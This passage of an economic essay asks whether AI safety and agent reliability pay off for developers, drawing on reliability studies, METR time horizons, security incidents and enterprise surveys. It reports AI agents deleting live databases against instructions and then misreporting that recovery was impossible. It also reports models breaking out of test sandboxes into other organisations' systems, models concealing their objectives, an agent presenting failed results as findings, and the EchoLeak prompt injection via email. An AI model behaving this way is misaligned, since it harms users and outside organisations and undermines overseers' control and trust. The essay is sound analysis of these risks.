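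Some safety work both protects customers and helps prevent catastrophe. Training an agent to resist prompt injection protects the retailer's refunds and also makes it harder for an attacker to take over thousands of agents at once. Anthropic's policy lists limiting what AI systems can access and monitoring what they do among the likely ways to prevent an AI from sabotaging its own developer. A bank would want similar controls on an agent that handled payments. If most safety work were like this, customers would be paying for much of the protection against catastrophe without meaning to.

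Other work helps either customers or the public, with little overlap. Keeping a service online does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Obedience can even make one more likely, because a model that follows every instruction will also follow a criminal's. Blocking weapons-related requests protects the public, but ordinary customers notice the filter only when it blocks a legitimate request.

It is also unclear whether the good behaviour customers see is evidence of how models behave where it matters most. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A model hiding its aims would presumably still issue refunds correctly, so the retailer would have no complaints. The prospectus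 also says that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. If the models undermined that work, customers might not find out until much later, if at all.

### Whether trust increases exposure

A safer agent can cause more total harm, because people use it more and check it less. In the first example of the delegation threshold, a failure costs the company $500, and a reviewer who costs $15 a run catches 90% of failures. If the agent fails 4% of the time, review is worth its cost, and only four failures get through in every 1,000 runs. If the agent improves and fails 3% of the time, the company saves money by dropping the reviewer, and 30 failures get through instead of four.

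The company gains from this because it saves more on review than it loses to mistakes. But if each failure also costs someone outside the company $500, outsiders' losses rise from $2,000 to $15,000 per 1,000 runs. A company that had to pay for those losses too would keep the reviewer until the failure rate fell below about 1.7%.

The same could happen with rarer and much worse failures. Anthropic's policy treats an AI system as a possible source of catastrophic sabotage partly because people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Selling a trusted agent to large companies tends to create both conditions.

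People who think safety pays can answer that companies will use somebody's agents anyway, so it is better if they use the safest. Whether outsiders benefit depends on what the safer agent replaces. If it causes half as many incidents per task as a rival's agent and only takes over the rival's tasks, outsiders benefit. If it also takes on tasks that people used to do without such incidents, outsiders are worse off once it handles more than twice as many tasks as the rival's agent did.

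## Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

Developers are making AI agents more capable very quickly. If reliability rises with capability, companies will soon be able to trust agents with more work, even if no developer spends extra on reliability. A developer that had invested heavily in reliability would reach the success rates at which companies stop checking agents' work only a little before its rivals. If reliability lags behind capability, companies will distrust agents for longer and that investment will be worth more.

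### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, tests whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. The researchers compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service conversations in which the agent can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

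They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also ran it with reworded instructions, with tools that failed a fifth of the time, and with data in unfamiliar formats. They asked the agent how confident it was in its work, and had an AI model check whether it had broken any rules. They calculated twelve metrics from these runs.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
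| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

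(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that the agent gets right half the time scores 0, one that it gets right 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that it always gets right scores 1. A task that it always gets wrong also scores 1, because the metric measures whether a buyer can know what to expect.

Two agents with 90% accuracy can therefore differ a great deal. If one always succeeds at nine kinds of refund request and always fails at the tenth, its consistency is 1, and the retailer can send the tenth kind to a clerk. If the other succeeds 90% of the time at every kind, its consistency is 0.64, and the retailer has no such way to avoid the failures. (Five runs per task flatter the agents slightly. One that truly succeeded half the time would score about 0.2 on average, because some sets of five runs come out lopsided by luck.)

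The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety. An agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of how often it breaks a rule and how severe its violations are, where the most severe kind counts as 1. An agent that did something disastrous in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and including that score would raise most agents' averages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average hides rare disasters, so they treat any fall in safety as a separate warning.

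### Two years of new models

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured and can go wrong in fewer ways. No developer stood out from the others.

The metrics changed very differently. Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates much better. They were also better at telling their own successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which matters to a retailer.

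Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. They also think developers probably trained their models deliberately to be better calibrated and to break fewer rules. If so, the parts of reliability that improved most did so partly because developers invested in them.

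Some of the lag in consistency may come from the metric. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 80%, its consistency rises by only 0.36, but the smaller step from 80% to 99% adds 0.60. If a new model solves a problem half the time and the old one never solved it, consistency falls from 1 to 0, though no buyer would prefer the old model. Consistency could therefore stay flat while agents improve, and then rise quickly.

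The results also come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of tools, and an AI model judged safety. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. The study left out attacks such as prompt injection, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more secure.

### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it would do so about 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, about 99% of the time.

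The same arithmetic applies to a run of separate jobs. An agent that gets a refund right 90% of the time will get eight in a row right only about 43% of the time. With eight attempts at a single task, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Programmers can often use an agent this way because they can test each attempt and keep one that works, but a retailer can't issue a customer's refund several times and then choose the correct one.

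Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes. If the agent with 99% success per step repairs half of its errors before they do damage, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, its chance rises to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, attributes the increase in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But an agent can only repair errors it notices, so repair should help more in coding, where a failed test reveals the error, than in customer service.

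Errors often aren't independent either. If the retailer's agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails at the tenth, eight requests of one randomly chosen kind will all succeed 90% of the time, not the 43% expected if errors were independent. Dependence can also make failures more likely. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so a company can't just multiply their failure rates. Suppose one agent errs in 5% of cases and a second agent, checking its work, misses 5% of errors. If their failures were independent, 0.25% of cases would go wrong, but if the second agent tends to miss the errors the first one makes, the figure could be close to 5%.

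### What long time horizons imply

The best evidence that reliability rises with capability comes from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

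A buyer cares less about a 27-hour task that works half the time than about a short one that nearly always works. Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that this rate is the same for all tasks. With a 50% horizon of H hours, an agent then completes a task of t hours with probability

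2^(−t/H).

If the horizon H is 27 hours, the agent completes about 97% of one-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Under the same assumption, each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on any short task, so at the current pace that rate would fall about tenfold in a year.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to check the assumption. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last two columns extend the results to 99% horizons, first with Ord's model and then with the kind of curve METR fits to its data.

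| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, Ord's model | 99% horizon, Ord's model | 99% horizon, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 2 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 13 min | 9 seconds |

(METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, so the Opus figures are approximate.)

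Both models fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, so the figures of 97% and 23 minutes are probably too optimistic. The nine-second figure is also unreliable. It would mean that Opus 4.6 needed shorter tasks than GPT-5 to reach 99%, and it comes from extending a curve far beyond the results it fits well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow much as the other two have, since those follow very similar trends.

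Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Under Ord's model, an AI should fail a 2-minute task only about a fifteenth as often as a 30-minute one. If the two are about as hard, a company gains little reliability by splitting a half-hour job into small pieces, and may lose some because every piece must then succeed.

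Assuming that all tasks carry the same risk is also misleading. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which took a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a "50%" agent can be quite predictable on most individual tasks, and a company learns more by trying an agent repeatedly on its own job than by looking up the agent's horizon. A few trials are not enough, though. METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would still succeed all six times slightly more often than not.

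METR's tasks are also easier to specify and score than most work. Many come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. The November update added tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. But the models are improving at this, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

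### Guessing

An agent that doesn't know something can say so, in which case the company usually hands the case to a person. If it guesses instead, it may issue a wrong refund. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

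These rates are shares of the questions that a model didn't get right, so a model that gets most questions right may have a high rate and still make few errors in total. But differences this large can matter more than how many questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 70% of a company's questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to about 18% of all the questions. Another answers only 60% correctly but guesses wrong on just 4% of the rest. It is wrong less than 2% of the time, which makes it much safer to leave unsupervised even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

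The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and configure their models. If guessing just fell as models became more capable, leading models of the same generation shouldn't differ by a factor of 15. Developers can therefore probably improve reliability somewhat by reducing guessing, though a model that guesses less may also hand over questions it would have answered correctly.

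### Agents on real work

Office work is usually harder to grade than answers to factual questions. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

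In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is some evidence against the view that reliability follows from general capability.

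A model that meets 65% of requirements on average may meet all of a task's requirements much less often. If a task had ten requirements and the model met each one 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With a rate of 82% for each requirement, it would meet all ten 14% of the time, and with 95%, 60% of the time. Models could therefore improve for a long time before a company noticed any acceptable work, and then become useful suddenly. Something like this has happened at Epoch, where Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

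OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, Ord's model predicts about 93% success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents may not have that horizon, but the difference is large enough to suggest that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to performance on messy work.

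The figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. However, METR didn't measure those longer horizons, and at least one extrapolation looks too high. That extrapolation gives the best model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, nearly as long as the best 50% horizon in METR's November update. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The gap is probably real, but smaller than Naam's largest ratios suggest.

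### The same job and harder jobs

Suppose that in March 2025 a company gave an agent with a one-hour horizon jobs that take people an hour, and the agent succeeded half the time. Under Ord's model, today's best agent would succeed at the same jobs about 97% of the time. But if the company now gave it jobs that take people 27 hours, it would again succeed half the time. The company's success rate would be unchanged, even though today's agent would be far better at the one-hour jobs.

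Much of the disagreement about reliability comes from mixing up these two comparisons. METR's trend and Epoch's chart task suggest that agents are becoming reliable at jobs they used to find hard. Epoch's other tasks and the failures at OpenAI involve work still near the limit of what agents can do. That limit keeps moving, so there will probably always be recent examples of agents failing at something important.

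This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' result, which showed little gain in reliability when old and new models were given the same tasks, because they designed their score to be independent of accuracy. A model that used to fail at a refund every time and now succeeds every time has the same outcome consistency as before, even though the retailer's agent has gone from useless to excellent. The retailer still lacks a good way to tell which of the remaining cases will go wrong. On jobs that stay the same, then, failures do seem to become rarer as agents become more capable. It is less clear that the failures also become easier to predict, or rare enough for work where one mistake is very expensive.

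OpenAI's records are the closest thing to a test in live use of whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty between January and July. Comparing rates within each category prevents a shift towards harder tasks from hiding an improvement. But more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and may have learned to pick ones that suit the agents.

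Better field data would come from tracking one job across several versions of an agent. The retailer could keep a fixed set of past refund requests, run each new version on all of them several times, and compare the results with those on live requests of the same kinds. For each version, it would record the number of requests, the failures, the money lost, and each time a clerk stepped in. It would need about 2,300 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

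Measuring how often rare disasters happen takes far more data. Even 30,000 requests without a serious failure would barely support the conclusion that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 requests. Few retailers could collect that many before the next version arrived, so developers or insurers would have to pool records from many customers. Pan and colleagues point out that most records of AI failures don't include how much the systems were used, which makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate. They want public registries of failures to report the number of systems in use, the hours they worked, or the number of tool calls they made.

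## Whether security incidents change what companies buy and what they let agents do

Few companies use agents on enough cases to learn from their own records how often an agent does something disastrous. Most will learn about that risk from incidents at other companies. A company that hears of an incident can leave the vendor, pause new purchases, require human approval again, spend more on safeguards, or do nothing.

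| Response | Where it would show |
|---|---|
| Leaving the vendor | Cancelled contracts and fewer renewals |
| Pausing purchases | Deals that close late, and fewer new customers |
| Restoring human approval | Agents' permission settings and approval logs |
| Spending on safeguards | Security budgets |
| Doing nothing | No change in any of these |

Sales figures reflect customers leaving or pausing, but they give little information about whether customers require a person to approve what agents do. Sales can even rise after an incident if worried customers buy monitoring tools from the same vendor.

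A company that changes nothing after another company's security incident may be acting sensibly, because its own agents may already be restricted. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported in early July that all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms it studied limited agents to looking things up. If a retailer's agent can only look up orders, the retailer has no approval requirement to restore after another company's agent deletes a database.

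### Four incidents from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The agent had access to the live database, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

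Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund. The company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. These changes protected customers without making the agent more reliable.

Replit's sales show no sign that customers left in large numbers. The company put its annualised revenue at about $100m in June 2025 and $150m in September, and Lemkin kept building on Replit. Growth that fast could hide many departures, but it doesn't suggest that new customers were deterred for long.

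EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw and published it in June 2025. An attacker could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might read the message alongside the company's documents, follow the instructions and leak confidential information. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the attacker didn't need a password, because Copilot already had permission to read the documents.

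Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. With no known victims and nothing to install, few customers had a reason to reconsider Copilot. Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats the following January, but that total doesn't show whether any company restricted the documents Copilot could search.

The theft at Salesloft in August 2025 did lead customers to leave. Attackers stole access tokens, which let one program into another, from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, so the attackers could copy records from those accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers gained the access that customers had given Drift, though its AI hadn't malfunctioned.

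Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens. Salesforce then removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Salesloft took the product offline in September. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company and one of the victims, removed all Salesloft software from its systems. It's hard to tell how many other customers would have left by choice, because Drift was unavailable for a time.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage that cut rental companies off from bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation that it had deleted the data to "fix" a mismatch in login details and should have asked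 first.

Crane blamed the industry rather than one bad agent, saying it was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards. A customer that believes this has little reason to switch coding agents, but good reason to stop whichever one it uses from accessing the live database.

Mallett also wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anysphere made the tool, and Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the trade press can confuse the two companies, some buyers probably will too, so the company that loses sales after an incident may not be the one that could have prevented it.

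### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed

The incidents of summer 2026 were more alarming technically, but most of the harm fell on organisations that hadn't given the agents any work. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the models were looking for the test's answers. The models also used a small number of accounts on other services.

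OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models obtained limited private data, but that the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products ran. The company tightened its controls, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and brought in outside investigators.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

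Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its training while it added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It also describes pausing most new features and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These changes were expensive, but they began in April, so customers' reactions to the July disclosure can't have caused them.

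Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. According to Shepparton News, its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test, and Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta had launched its first coding agent the day before the disclosure (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

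*After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes a later case that came to light in September, in which an OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national healthcare database in Australia. It also mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may have to investigate tens of thousands of breaches by their agents.

The loudest reactions came from people other than customers. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details from OpenAI. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's safeguards. After further hacks, Capelouto (2026) reported in *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* that by October governments were taking a harder line on AI. New rules could eventually affect what companies buy, even if the companies aren't worried.

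Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned losing a customer in its statements, though neither had much reason to disclose such a loss. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter of its disclosure, but more slowly than before. The US government's ban on Anthropic, the best-known ban on an AI developer in 2026, came months before these disclosures and arose from a dispute over contract terms.

Even Hugging Face worked more closely with OpenAI after the intrusion. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent. The two companies investigated together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence.

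A customer might have had good reasons not to react. The models in these tests lacked safeguards that ordinary customers get, and Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. A retailer could reasonably decide that it had learned little about the agent that handles its refunds, though it did learn that the developers' staff had failed to contain their own models for weeks or months.

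The disclosures could also have raised trust. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet. Buyers who care about a seller's integrity should count the disclosure in its favour. If buyers punish every disclosure, developers will have less reason to search their records for incidents.

Advice to companies was mostly about how to control agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) discusses how to limit agents' autonomy, contain their failures and recover from mistakes. A company that followed this advice would keep its agents but restrict them. A practitioner TechTarget interviewed, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata of the hearing-technology company Starkey Hearing, warned that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

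### What VentureBeat's surveys found

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has the best survey evidence that companies restricted their agents that summer. It asked companies about production changes, meaning changes to software or systems in live use. An agent's changes can go live after a person approves them, or as soon as they pass automated tests.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August surveys. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some production changes without human review, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The June results come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and some of the July results come from Renascence's *85% of companies burned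 by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026).

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed production changes, or preparing to | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | – | 20% | 42% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass tests and then fail customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |
| Fully trust automated tests | 5% | 13% | – |

(August's 61% covers only organisations that test before deployment. VentureBeat may have used different groups for some of the June and July figures.)

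In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already exempted some low-risk agents or changes from review, and another 24% were preparing to. So the 56% includes many companies that hadn't yet let an agent make unreviewed changes. Some of the fall could be companies dropping plans, which is easier than revoking permissions an agent already has.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from July. If the same proportion of respondents used autonomous agents in both months, the standard 95% confidence interval for the fall is 6 to 32 points. But this calculation assumes random samples, and VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members, so the August respondents may simply have been more cautious.

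Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July, but this doesn't explain the drop in support for unreviewed changes. In July they supported such changes more than other respondents did, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Their own support fell from 88% to 61%. If their share among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents was about the same as in the full survey, support among the other respondents at those organisations fell from roughly 65% to 50%.

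The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month, which raises more doubt about whether the two groups were comparable. Companies don't usually adopt software that quickly, especially from a vendor whose models have just broken into another company. The August survey probably reached a different sort of company, which could also explain some of the fall in support for unreviewed changes.

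July may also have been unusually high. If the June figure covers only organisations with autonomous agents, the fall from June to August was 10 points, which could be due to chance. If it covers all respondents, the comparable August figure is 47% and the fall was 19 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

The apparent rise in failures is even weaker evidence. If a fifth of the August respondents did no testing before deployment, August's 61% would be about 49% of all respondents, the same as in July.

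The cause of the fall in support is unknown. Worry about the disclosures is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs shortly before the August survey and Meta made its own early that month. But companies may also have had trouble with their own agents, or found it harder than expected to remove the reviewer. Plumb rules out a later essay, from September, in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development.

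Spending plans barely moved. Asked which single investment in reliability or testing would grow most over the next year, 30% of August respondents chose human review, compared with 31% in July. Monitoring of live systems went from 30% to 26%, automated testing from 19% to 21%, and safety and policy testing from 16% to 11%. Another 11% expected no increase in August. If companies really meant to have people approve twice as much of their agents' work, we'd expect more of them to plan to pay for reviewers. (They may have meant to keep reviewers they already had.)

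In the July survey, according to Renascence, 85% of companies that had seen an agent pass testing and then fail customers were moving to remove human review. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that these companies trusted automated tests less than others did, yet were giving agents autonomy faster.

This doesn't show that failures make companies bolder, because companies that use many agents have more chances to see one fail and also save more by removing reviewers. Causation could also run the other way, since a failure is more likely to reach customers at a company that has already removed its reviewers. To distinguish these explanations, VentureBeat would have to follow the same companies from before their first failure.

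Agents still had plenty of autonomy in the autumn. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said that their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their organisation approved and controlled it. The questions and respondents differed from those in August, so the results can't show whether the caution seen then lasted.

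### Evidence from earlier breaches

Economists and marketing researchers have studied older kinds of breach for longer, with better data. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues examined attacks on US companies in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021). When attackers took customers' personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the attack, and sales growth fell at large firms and at retailers. Attacks that didn't expose such information had much less effect. Share prices of other firms in the same industry also fell.

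This suggests that customers respond when they are harmed themselves. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents mostly harmed outsiders, so on this evidence they should have reduced the developers' sales less than a leak of customers' own records would have. The fall in other firms' share prices also supports the idea that AI developers share a reputation.

*The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used purchase records from a single retailer that suffered a breach. It compared shoppers whose data the breach had exposed with shoppers whose data it hadn't, before and after the announcement. The exposed shoppers spent less and moved some of their purchases to the retailer's unaffected sales channels. The retailer's most loyal customers reacted least.

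A company that keeps its agent but stops it from making unreviewed changes is doing something similar. It stays with the seller but avoids the part of the product it now thinks is dangerous. The analogy is loose because a shopper can go to another shop the same afternoon, while a company may need months to replace an agent.

CrowdStrike's customers are a closer match. On 19 July 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The crash was a mistake, not an attack, but it was very public and harmed the company's own customers.

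Nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. The company reported gross retention of 97% at the end of October 2024, down less than half a percentage point. Gross retention is the share of the previous year's recurring revenue that came from customers who haven't left since.

The October retention figure came too early to show the outage's full effect, because most customers' contracts hadn't yet come up for renewal. If contracts lasted a year and expired evenly through it, only about 28% would have expired since the outage. A half-point fall in yearly retention would then mean that the share leaving at renewal had risen by nearly two points, from about 3% to almost 5%. But gross retention was still 97% in January, when just over half of such contracts would have expired, so few customers can have left.

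CrowdStrike paid in other ways. Some deals that it had expected to sign in late July slipped to later quarters, which is what a pause in purchases looks like. It gave customers extra products or longer subscriptions at no added cost to keep them. Its net revenue retention fell from 115% in October to 112% in January, so existing customers were still spending more than a year earlier, but the increase was shrinking. (Two years later, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help investigate the Hugging Face incident.)

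### Why customers stay

Leaving is expensive, so a company can lose trust in a vendor and still be better off staying. Let q be the yearly chance that the company now assigns to a serious incident with its current agent, and q′ the chance it assigns with a rival's. An incident would cost it L, it plans to use an agent for T more years, and switching costs S. If the two agents are otherwise equal, the company should leave only if

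(q − q′)LT > S.

Suppose the retailer used to think both chances were 1%, and after an incident it raises its estimate for its own agent to 3%. With a loss of $2m and three more years of use, its expected losses from incidents are now $120,000 higher if it stays than if it switches. If it costs $200,000 to connect a new agent, retrain staff and rewrite procedures, the retailer stays. If switching costs only $50,000, the retailer should leave unless the vendor offers a discount worth at least $70,000, in which case the vendor keeps the customer but loses money.

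The retailer would also have to find out whether the new agent was reliable. In the earlier example, a company needed about 90 clean cases, each with a $15 review, before it could let an agent act alone. That costs $1,350 for one kind of task and $54,000 for 40 kinds.

The benefit of leaving a vendor depends on how it compares with the alternative. If the news also makes the retailer raise its estimate for the rival's agent to 2.5%, switching saves it only $30,000. Three large developers disclosed incidents in just over two weeks in 2026, so a customer who wanted to leave one of them for safety reasons may have been unsure which vendor to switch to.

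A company can restrict its agent even if no other vendor is better. The retailer's expected loss over three years has risen from $60,000 to $180,000. If a lower refund limit would halve that loss, the limit is worth up to $90,000 to the retailer, whatever it thinks of other vendors. An incident that makes buyers distrust the whole industry should therefore lead many of them to restrict their agents but few to leave their vendors. The August survey is consistent with this, as is the earlier example of a company that brought back its reviewer in response to news of a leak.

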